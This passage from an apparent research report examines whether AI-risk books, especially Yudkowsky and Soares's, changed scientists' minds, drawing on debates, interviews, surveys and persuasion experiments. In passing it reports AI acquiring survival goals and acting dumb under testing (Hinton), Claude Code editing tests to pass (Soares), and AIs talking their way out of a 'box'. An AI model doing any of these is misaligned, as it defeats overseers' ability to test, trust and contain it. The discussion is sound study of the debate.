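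Russell P. Johnson, a religious studies scholar at the University of Chicago, develops Becker's argument in *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, published by Religion News Service. He describes a story by Arthur C. Clarke in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious and wipes out humanity. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, later called the story an inspiration. Johnson thinks warnings about AI can have the same effect by making the technology seem inevitable and persuading people that they had better build it first.

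He also draws on *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They advise readers to ignore both utopian and catastrophic visions and look at who holds power now and how existing AI affects jobs, the environment and public information. The science writer Philip Ball takes a similar view in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), which appeared after Coxon's resignation had set off another round of warnings. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction and that journalists should question where it comes from.

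In his endorsement, Huw Price responds to the charge that the book is advertising for the AI industry. He says Yudkowsky and Soares don't come from that industry and were writing about the risk before it took its present form. Their demands are also hard to explain as marketing, since a treaty that halted AI development would ruin the companies the book supposedly helps. Becker accepts that the two men are not grifters but argues that even sincere warnings can benefit the industry, so their sincerity doesn't refute his claim.

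Aaronson offers some evidence for Becker's side. He says Yudkowsky's early warnings drew the attention of people such as Elon Musk to AI, and that this contributed directly to the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. If so, Yudkowsky helped speed up the race he was trying to prevent, which Aaronson calls one of the great ironies of our time. But Yudkowsky wrote those warnings long before the new book came out in 2025. By then the companies existed and had raised enormous sums, so another warning was much less likely to give anyone the idea of starting an AI company.

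A separate complaint was that the book directs attention to the wrong problems. Aron thought people should spend their effort on "problems of science fact", such as climate change. Paul Topping, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, wanted society to concentrate on AI's current problems. To argue for waiting, he compared the authors to someone who worries about an asteroid a hundred years away and assumes nobody will get better at deflecting asteroids in the meantime. Russell had used an asteroid analogy to argue for starting early.

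Aaronson replied that reasonable people in 2015 would have said the same. They would have wanted to discuss bias in Facebook's algorithm rather than machines that write college essays or solve Olympiad mathematics problems, and those machines arrived within ten years. Another commenter, matt, objected that the people of 2015 would still have been right. He thought those who worried early achieved little, because useful alignment work had to wait for real systems to study.

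In 2008, Aaronson asked Yudkowsky's followers what exactly they wanted him to do, and he still thinks that was a fair objection. But he believes the answer is now straightforward, since governments can require more safety and openness from AI companies and fund more alignment research. Some of these measures would also help with present harms. For example, requiring companies to disclose how they test their models would be useful to people worried about biased software as well as those worried about extinction.

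Neither doctor thought he had to choose between these concerns, perhaps because doctors are used to treating a patient's present illness while trying to prevent a worse one. Lawson opens his review with the state of the National Health Service, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the climate emergency, then adds superintelligence to the list. Huntington mentions that AI can invent diagnoses and treatments, but he thinks the danger described in the book is much greater.

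## Did If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies change any scientist's public position?

The best-documented candidate is the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. In March 2026, six months after the book came out, he showed it to an audience in New York, said he had to agree with Soares and called for a treaty against superintelligence. But he didn't say that the book had persuaded him, or even that he had read it. He had also announced a change of mind about AI eight years earlier, which he credited to a podcast.

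Tyson directs the Hayden Planetarium at the American Museum of Natural History and hosts the podcast StarTalk. He is best known for explaining science to the public, so he is a borderline case as a scientist.

### What had Tyson said before?

Every year Tyson chairs a public debate at the American Museum of Natural History in memory of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The debate on 13 February 2018 was about AI, and Max Tegmark was on the panel. The transcript, *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), shows that Tyson was fairly relaxed about AI. He told a questioner that people get used to machines taking over human jobs. He said that nobody panics because an airport tram has no driver, and that airliners that once had four people in the cockpit now barely need one.

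He ended the evening with what he called an "A.I. epiphany". He had said in public that he was "fearless" of AI because he could unplug or shoot a machine that got out of hand. Then he heard a podcast in which Sam Harris mentioned this remark to a guest who worked on AI. When they discussed whether people could keep a dangerous AI "in a box", cut off from the internet and the economy, the guest said, "It gets out of the box every time."

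Tyson concluded that a machine much cleverer than he was would understand what he felt and wanted, and could therefore find an argument that convinced him to let it out. He didn't need to know the argument to see the danger. He compared people to chimps who have agreed to stay out of a room because they suspect a trap. Someone throws in a banana, which the chimps had not foreseen, and one of them goes in.

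Tyson had forgotten the guest's name. It was probably Yudkowsky, whose conversation with Harris had come out about a week earlier. If so, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* helped change Tyson's mind, but more than seven years before the book existed. It is hard to tell how much his view changed. Tyson finished by saying "Yes, we're all going to die", then "No", and the audience laughed. He didn't suggest doing anything about the risk.

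He later heard from both sides on his own podcast, StarTalk. One guest was Steve Omohundro, an early proponent of instrumental convergence. The episode, *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, is undated, but it introduces Omohundro as a winner of a 2024 award from the Future of Life Institute.

Another StarTalk guest, Adam Becker, later reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book harshly, or may already have done so. His episode, *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, is also undated, though the hosts treat his 2025 book as new. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but Becker is evidently the one who calls runaway AI progress "a science fiction story". He also says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares runs, gives its staff no retirement accounts because it thinks the end is near. Tyson had therefore heard a scornful account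 of Soares's colleagues as well as sympathetic accounts of their ideas.

### The Hinton interview

Tyson came much closer to his later position when he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton for StarTalk. The Singju Post (2026) dates its transcript of the interview to 28 February, 17 days before the debate with Soares.

Hinton told Tyson that AI agents quickly acquire the aim of surviving, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument. He also said that an AI may act dumb when it suspects a test. When Tyson asked where engineers could install guardrails, Hinton described paying people to rate a model's answers. He compared this to writing a huge program full of bugs and then trying to fix them all. One of Tyson's co-hosts asked for a better approach, and Hinton said nobody knew of one.

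Tyson then described "a little evolution" in his own thinking. A few years earlier, he had believed he could keep an AI locked in a box. But he "kept thinking about it" and imagined an AI that claimed to have found a cure for a sick relative and asked to be let out so that it could tell the doctors. He said he would let it out whether or not the claim was true. Hinton agreed, and compared the situation to working for a class of three-year-olds, where anyone could take control by promising the children free candy for a week.

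Tyson told the same story in 2018, but that version included Harris and his guest. Within days of hearing the podcast, he credited it with the change. By 2026 he attributed the change to his own reflection. He may only have been shortening the story, but someone who had only the later version would not learn about the podcast.

They then discussed whether countries would cooperate on AI. Hinton said countries cooperate when their interests coincide, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at the height of the Cold War to avoid a nuclear war. He doesn't expect cooperation on cyberattacks or fake election videos, which countries use against each other. But no government wants AI to take control from people, so he thinks that if China discovered how to prevent this, it would tell the Americans at once. Tyson called this "the AI version of nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from a nuclear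 war would block out the sun and kill the winners along with the losers. His one reservation was that a leader who belonged to a death cult might not mind if everyone died.

### What happened in March 2026?

The 2026 Asimov debate, on 17 March, was again about AI. The six panellists were Soares; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; the computer scientists Latanya Sweeney and Chris Callison-Burch; the AI scholar Kate Crawford; and the statistician Cynthia Rush. Tyson began by disclosing that he had joined a lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic for using pirated copies of his books.

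In the transcript of the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), Soares accepts that giving AI weapons raises real problems but argues that the greater danger lies elsewhere. He says that nobody gave humanity guns, yet ten thousand people could start on the savanna with only their hands and brains and eventually produce nuclear weapons. AI companies, he argues, are trying to automate this ability. As an example of AI pursuing the wrong aim, he says that when a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for software that passes certain tests, it sometimes edits the tests to make them easier.

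Schmidt answered that users could prevent this by telling the system to follow every step. Soares replied, "Sometimes." Schmidt insisted that it would, and Soares said that people could either trust such systems or check them. Later Soares compared AI companies to engineers who want to build a nuclear power station near your home. In his comparison, when you ask about safety, the engineers say that one team is trying to find out what is happening inside the reactor and another is measuring whether it is exploding.

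Near the end, Tyson asked each panellist to describe the world in 2030. Soares hoped governments would by then be negotiating a treaty against building AI smarter than people with anything like present methods. Governments could still keep self-driving cars and AI that helps design drugs. He thought this would be easier than controlling nuclear weapons.

Tyson closed the debate, after Schmidt. He repeated his point from 2018 that people get used to each advance in AI and stop noticing it. Chess programs and Siri once amazed everyone, he said, and now nobody thinks twice about letting a computer choose the route to Grandma's house. But this time he made an exception for AI that exceeds all human intelligence. "I have to agree with Nate," he said. He said the Cold War had eased partly because both sides realised that a nuclear exchange would kill everybody, and he expected people to negotiate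 again as the danger from AI became more real. He wanted to keep the AI that produces new medicines, but he said of superhuman AI that "that branch of AI is lethal" and that everyone should agree by treaty not to build it.

He used the comparison to explain why he thinks countries could agree on a treaty, but he took for granted that superintelligence would be lethal. The comparison also has a weakness, because both sides in the Cold War knew what a hydrogen bomb would do. Schmidt had just told the same audience that people could contain a superintelligence, and a government that believed Schmidt would have much less reason to sign.

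A clip of the speech circulated widely. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* reported Tyson's call for a treaty without mentioning Soares or the book, so its readers would have thought the idea was his own.

### Why did he call for a treaty?

The timing is consistent with the book having influenced Tyson, since he had not made this demand in the earlier debate or to Hinton, and the book makes it at length. But no dated record of his view from the months just before publication turned up, and nothing he said on stage shows that he had read the book. He called it "the most depressing title ever". He held up Crawford's book too, so this may have been a host's courtesy. None of the reports of his later interviews quotes him mentioning the book.

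There is better evidence that Tyson was influenced by the live exchange than by the book. He named Soares, not the book, and like Soares a few minutes earlier, he proposed a treaty that would ban superintelligence and leave other AI alone. But he may already have been leaning this way when he arrived. Early in the evening, he joked about human extinction so often that he apologised and said he should be more neutral.

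Tyson's reasoning shows Hinton's influence. He argued that enemies cooperate when they would all lose, as Hinton had argued to him 17 days before. However, Tyson thought of the nuclear winter comparison himself, and he had his own reasons to think about war. He grew up during the Cold War and served with Schmidt on a Pentagon advisory board that drew up principles for the military use of AI. He told the audience about the interview but did not say that Hinton had persuaded him.

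AI's progress probably mattered too. In 2018 the panellist from IBM said he was a long way from building general intelligence, and pointed out that a human brain runs on 20 watts. By 2026 Tyson had watched a chatbot produce in seconds an equation he had learned late in life. In his closing speech he listed milestones computers had already passed and suggested that superintelligence might be nearer than people think.

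These causes probably worked together. Tyson began to worry because of the 2018 podcast, progress made the worry seem urgent, and he got a reason to expect cooperation from Hinton and the proposal itself from Soares. The book may have helped indirectly by making Soares a more attractive guest, but the American Museum of Natural History advertised him only as the president of his institute.

Tyson has since sounded milder. In May 2026 he and his co-hosts interviewed the computer scientist Jaron Lanier for an episode called "There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)" (transcribed in Pangambam S, 2026, *StarTalk*). In August he appeared on a Fox comedy programme, in a segment that Addvensky headlined "Get AI To Solve Its Own Problem" (2026, *Neil deGrasse Tyson*), a plan Yudkowsky and Soares think is bad.

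On 17 September a reporter stopped Neil deGrasse Tyson in New York to ask about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026), he acknowledged the risk but stressed how much good AI could do. He wanted guardrails at the "edge" of the technology and called on world leaders and company bosses to prevent a "mutual assured destruction scenario". This is compatible with his speech in March, but guardrails are a weaker demand than a ban. A street interview on a celebrity news site is weak evidence, and he may have said more than the site reported. Still, he spoke after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and if events had been moving him steadily towards Soares's position, he might have sounded more alarmed.

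### Did anyone else change position?

The other panellists heard the same arguments as Tyson, and none of them said Soares had changed their mind. Callison-Burch called the idea of AI killing everyone "speculative fiction" and worried more about jobs. Sweeney and Crawford kept returning to the harm AI already does. Schmidt accepted that there should be limits, especially once AI systems can improve themselves, but he had written his own book on the subject and was not conceding anything new.

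Rush, who is only partly an outsider because she researches the mathematics of machine learning, said a chatbot is an equation, though one that would fill a mile-high stack of paper. She couldn't see such a thing becoming very dangerous, at least in the short term. She argued that a bigger equation would not start to pursue its own goals, because engineers would first have to build extra parts that let it remember and act. One panellist replied that a house cat is just biochemistry and harmless, but tigers are biochemistry too. (The transcript attributes this reply to Callison-Burch, but it muddles the speakers elsewhere and the argument sounds like Soares's.) Rush may be right that size alone is not enough, but companies are already building the extra parts.

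None of these panellists said whether they had read the book. Among people who had read it, Karpf and Shanahan remained unpersuaded, and Aaronson had changed his mind before it came out. Lawson, the medical editor, is the closest to a convert, but he didn't say what he had believed before.

The other obvious place to look is an open letter that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a demand similar to the book's. It appeared in October 2025, about a month after the book. Miotti's article for the British radio station LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, names three signatories, none of them a scientist: Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Miotti, who runs an organisation that campaigns for a ban, credits Coxon's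 warning with making politicians recognise the danger in 2026.

The search did not cover the full list of signatories or earlier statements by the scientists on it, so some of those scientists may have credited the book.

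## What do surveys and experiments show about the effect of reading?

Many people who work on AI risk say something they read helped bring them into the field, but they give more credit to organisations and people they know. Researchers who measured people's opinions before and after they encountered the arguments have mostly found small changes. The search found no experiment that gave scientists outside AI one of the four books and measured their opinions afterwards.

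### How often do people credit a book?

The most detailed survey comes from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk and other causes. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed 217 people, most of whom did or were interested in "longtermist" work, which tries to protect the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the survey was by invitation only, and most invitations went to people whom the organisation or its advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good.

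Open Philanthropy asked about influences in two ways. Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they could expect to do, and chose the four most important. Later they saw a list of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and discussion groups, rated how much each had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most.

| Influence | Share of credit among the 34 listed items | Share when direct contact with particular people also counts |
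|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Particular people | Not included | About 30% |
| Books, articles and blog posts | 20–30% | About 15% |
| Groups and online forums | 10–20% | About 10% |

These are shares of credit, so they don't mean that one respondent in five joined because of a book. The right-hand column also leaves out about 62 per cent of the 867 items that respondents put among their top four, such as medical school or a supportive family, because they fitted none of these categories. If writing received 15 per cent of the remaining 38 per cent, it accounts for only about 6 per cent of all the items.

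Bostrom's works were among the most credited influences on several measures, as were those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Open Philanthropy counted each author's writings together, so we can't tell how much of Bostrom's credit belongs to *Superintelligence* rather than his papers. The survey came too early to test the other books fairly. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018, before *Human Compatible* appeared. *The Alignment Problem* came out while people were still answering the survey.

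Open Philanthropy also asked respondents how they had first come across effective altruism (the movement for doing good with evidence) or related ideas, including Bostrom's about existential risk. Another person was involved in 79 of the 217 cases. About nine respondents (4 per cent) first met the ideas in a class at school or university, and even fewer did so through Bostrom's work. He may therefore have mattered more to people who had already heard of the subject than to newcomers.

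Some of Bostrom's influence was indirect. Several respondents discovered the ideas through the blog Wait But Why, whose article on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. A reader of that article could have learned much of Bostrom's argument without reading his book, and would appear in the survey as influenced by the blog.

A regular survey of the wider effective altruism movement records where people first heard of it. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 6 per cent named a book and 4.5 per cent an article or blog, compared with 14 per cent who named someone they knew. In *EA Survey 2022*, 13.1 per cent named a book, article or blog post, and 22.6 per cent a personal contact. But many people join the movement because they care about poverty or animal welfare, so the books they named may not have been about AI.

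Podcasts have sometimes brought more people into effective altruism than books have. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 15.2 per cent of those who joined in 2020 had first heard of the movement through a podcast, and 59 per cent of those who gave details about the podcast named Sam Harris. That makes Harris the first source for about 9 per cent of the year's newcomers, more than the share who named any book in 2019. He interviewed one of the movement's founders in 2020, so these listeners may not have come for his views on AI either.

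Surveys of people interested specifically in AI safety are less helpful. AI Safety Support, which helped people start careers in the field, ran one in early 2021. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers questions about what information people lacked, what would help them and why they weren't working on AI safety, but none about whether a book got them interested. Academics wanted reading lists more often than people in industry did, but people who want a reading list are already interested in the subject.

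A member of the survey team estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so a question about how people entered the field would have overstated the importance of videos. In the same online discussion, another group mentioned a survey of 70 people, described as "what converted you". That is the question we want answered, but the group offered to share the results only in private.

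We found no breakdown of these answers by academic subject, so we don't know whether biologists credit books more often than philosophers do.

### Why can't these shares tell us how persuasive a book is?

Rose warns that Open Philanthropy's data mainly cover "success stories". People who read Bostrom and lost interest, or never had any, were not invited to take part.

Suppose that 100 people have gone into AI safety and 30 of them say a certain book persuaded them. (These numbers are invented.) To work out the book's success rate, we would also need to know how many people read it.

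| People who read the book | Recruits who name it | Share of readers who joined because of it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 30 | 0.01% |

A survey of the 100 recruits would give the same result in all three cases because it leaves out the readers who weren't persuaded. If 15 of the 30 would have joined anyway after hearing a podcast or talking to a friend, every percentage in the last column should be halved.

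The survey could give the same result even if the book discouraged people from entering the field. Suppose that, of 10,000 scientists with some interest in AI, 4,000 read the book and 6,000 don't. If 30 of the readers and 70 of the others go into AI safety, 30 per cent of recruits will again have read it. But only 0.75 per cent of readers joined, compared with about 1.2 per cent of non-readers. This wouldn't prove that the book discouraged anyone, since those who chose to read it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

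The surveys could also miss readers whom the books influenced. A survey of people who had changed career would not include a geneticist who read Russell, started to worry about AI and stayed in genetics. There may be many such scientists or hardly any.

To measure persuasion, researchers need to ask people what they think, give them something to read or discuss, and ask again. Ideally, they also have a comparison group that reads something else, because people's answers can change when they hear the same question twice, even if the reading had no effect.

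### Do forecasters persuade each other?

The longest tests come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it held a tournament for specialists on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with an exceptionally good record of predicting events in general. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss them, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

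Perhaps they hadn't tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute looked into this with a smaller group in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, suggested by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

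For eight weeks, the sceptical and worried participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31, both longer than most people need to read a book. Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

Before and after, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

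Even that fall was not entirely due to the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. When the researchers asked why, three of the six said that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

The two groups agreed about more than these figures suggest. The median sceptic thought there was a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant said 88 per cent. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Severe harm included extinction and a collapse in population or in human well-being. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future was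 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

The disagreement about this century seems to come from different starting assumptions. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived on most of the continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. That distrust is a serious obstacle for Bostrom and for Yudkowsky and Soares, who make arguments of this kind.

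The sceptics wanted a demonstration. One of the participants' best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI could do such things as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, only reduce a typical gap between a worried participant and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

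They also illustrate how much a good question of this kind could move one person. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent might go up to 3.4 per cent if the worrying event happens and down to 0.4 per cent if it doesn't. So a book could seriously influence a sceptic and still leave them far below its authors' estimates. The number may not matter much in practice, though. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

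The study shows that time, effort and a fair understanding of the other side are not always enough to change people's minds. It can't show how common such stubbornness is, since it included only 22 people and the institute chose them because they disagreed so strongly.

### What happens after people read a short argument?

The research group AI Impacts tested brief arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, with 500 people in the main one, and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away much of humanity's power, read one of eleven arguments, judged how compelling it was, and then gave the estimate again.

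One argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* closely resembles Bostrom's argument about capable machines with the wrong goals. The poll also included a deliberately irrelevant argument, that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, which AI Impacts introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity.

In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent gave the same answer twice. The average estimate started at 24 per cent and rose by about 1.3 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a rough calculation suggests that a gap as large as that between 20 and 15 per cent would still appear about one time in fifteen.

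The music argument in the poll was irrelevant, yet it was among the three rated most compelling and among the three worst at raising people's estimates. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. We should therefore be careful about treating praise for an argument as evidence that it worked.

Including counterarguments made a big difference. In the first small poll, AI Impacts printed them under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. All four books discuss objections or difficulties of some kind, but a book, unlike a short poll, has room to answer them at length.

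An appeal to expert opinion, which people who warn about AI often make, was the least effective argument at raising estimates. The argument gave 5 per cent as an example of what experts believe, but the median participant had started at 11 per cent. As a commenter pointed out, such a person might reasonably have lowered their estimate towards the experts' figure.

AI Impacts calls its poll "small and scrappy" and didn't check the data carefully. Severin Field ran a more formal experiment on people who knew much more about the subject, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

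They said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The survey software then assigned each person at random to one of four short passages:

- an essay by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of alignment
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
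- a Wired article about a way to prevent the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither extinction nor machines better than people at science

The Wired article served as the comparison. Afterwards, participants rated the nine statements again. Field found a slight shift towards concern, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. The four passages had similar effects, although readers found Russell's the most convincing. One participant complained that their passage contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

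The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. Answers typically varied by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, so the final answers of two groups this small would have to differ by about a full point for us to be reasonably sure of detecting it. Comparing each person's two answers is more sensitive, but the groups were still very small. The passages also took less than five minutes to read.

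Field's survey also gives some reason to expect reading to have a larger effect. About 63 per cent of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among people who knew the idea well, 29 per cent thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field therefore suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

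That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Safety researchers also learn these terms at work, so even a few of them in the sample would strengthen the correlation between knowing the terms and being worried. The reading experiment is a better test of the explanation because participants didn't choose their passages, and it found no clear effect.

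In an earlier pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings to 28 AI researchers drawn from a random selection of authors at three leading conferences. The researchers preferred technical pieces written by and for machine-learning researchers, and were less keen on philosophy. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, Russell was in the middle group and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith ranked last.

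The researchers' complaints were much like those in reviews of Bostrom's book. According to Gates and Burns, researchers wanted empirical evidence and "realistic" rather than "speculative" claims, and some disliked the emphasis on existential risk. AI researchers might therefore prefer Christian's or Russell's book to Bostrom's. But the study measured how much people liked and agreed with the texts, not whether the texts changed their views, and the music argument shows that these can differ greatly.

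### Has anyone tested one of the books?

The search found one measurement connected with any of the four books, and it concerned a talk. On 11 March 2026, six days before his New York debate, which Tyson hosted, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

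*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed anonymous surveys both beforehand and at the end. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent.

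Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Because they used the midpoint of each answer range, this larger rise means only that the middle person's answer moved from one range to the next.

The change depended on how much people said they already knew.

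| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The pattern makes sense, because newcomers have more to learn. However, the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard many new points might have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would exaggerate the pattern. The expert row contains only ten people, two of whom changed their answers.

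The event had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers after an hour on some other subject. In AI Impacts' poll, a fifth of people raised their estimates after reading a short argument, but nearly as many lowered them. At Harvard the rises outnumbered the falls by almost five to one, which is much harder to explain as careless answering. Social pressure is a more likely explanation, since people may feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard, though the anonymous survey would have reduced this.

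People also became more confident in their answers, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. The increase doesn't show whether they had good reason to, since a persuasive speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not he is right.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and he has an obvious interest in the result, though he and Kestin list many of the study's weaknesses. The audience was also far from typical, presumably because most sceptics had stayed away. Even before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

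We can learn little about scientists from these results. Twenty-three of the 89 worked in a scientific field outside universities and eight were academics of some kind, but these groups could include people who work on AI. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between people inside and outside universities. They also didn't ask who had read the book. Some people may have read it months earlier and made up their minds before they arrived, in which case any effect of the book would already appear in the first survey.

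We searched only briefly for trials from 2025 and 2026 that used a book or an extract, so we could have missed one.

### Would outside scientists react in the same way?

Outside scientists probably have more in common with the Harvard newcomers than with Field's AI experts. A marine biologist is unlikely to have a settled opinion about instrumental convergence, and her career doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Both are reasons to expect a book to influence her more. She also knows less about how AI works, so she may be less able to spot a bad argument, or may wait for AI researchers to agree.

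The forecasters are a better guide to scientists who already hold firm, considered views on AI risk. Steven Pinker, for example, has argued about AI for years, and the forecasting studies give no reason to think another book would change his mind much. Scientists may also share the sceptical forecasters' distrust of long theoretical arguments, as T. D. Wilson did in his review of *Superintelligence*.

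Researchers with rival theories sometimes design and run a study together, and *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what they said afterwards. About 34 per cent described a change in beliefs, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. They rarely gave up their original theory, but many came to see more clearly when it held. One participant objected that scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science".

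Unlike a chemist reading Russell, these scientists were defending their own work. They also had new data, which might be more persuasive than a book. Still, the results suggest that a scientist who learns something from an opposing argument will often refine a view before abandoning it. A survey that asks only whether a book changed someone's mind could miss this. Robin Lovelace, for example, said that *Human Compatible* had greatly improved his understanding, and he might not have known how to answer that question.

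The experiments with short texts may underestimate the effect of a book, because a reader of *Superintelligence* spends many hours with the argument, sees objections raised and answered, and can go back to a difficult step. But the forecasters spent longer than that and hardly changed their minds. We also don't know how long any change lasts, because Field asked people again straight after they had read a passage, and Kestin and Soares asked before the audience had gone home. People who were alarmed then may feel differently a month later.

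A larger trial could answer some of these questions. Researchers could recruit scientists outside AI and randomly assign half to read *Human Compatible* and half to read a popular book on another subject. They could ask everyone about AI before reading, just afterwards and six months later, including those who stopped partway through. Suppose 20 per cent of scientists would raise their estimates whatever they read, as in AI Impacts' poll, and 33 per cent would do so after reading Russell's book, as after the Harvard event. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 180 scientists in each group, roughly four times as many people as Field had at the end of his experiment.
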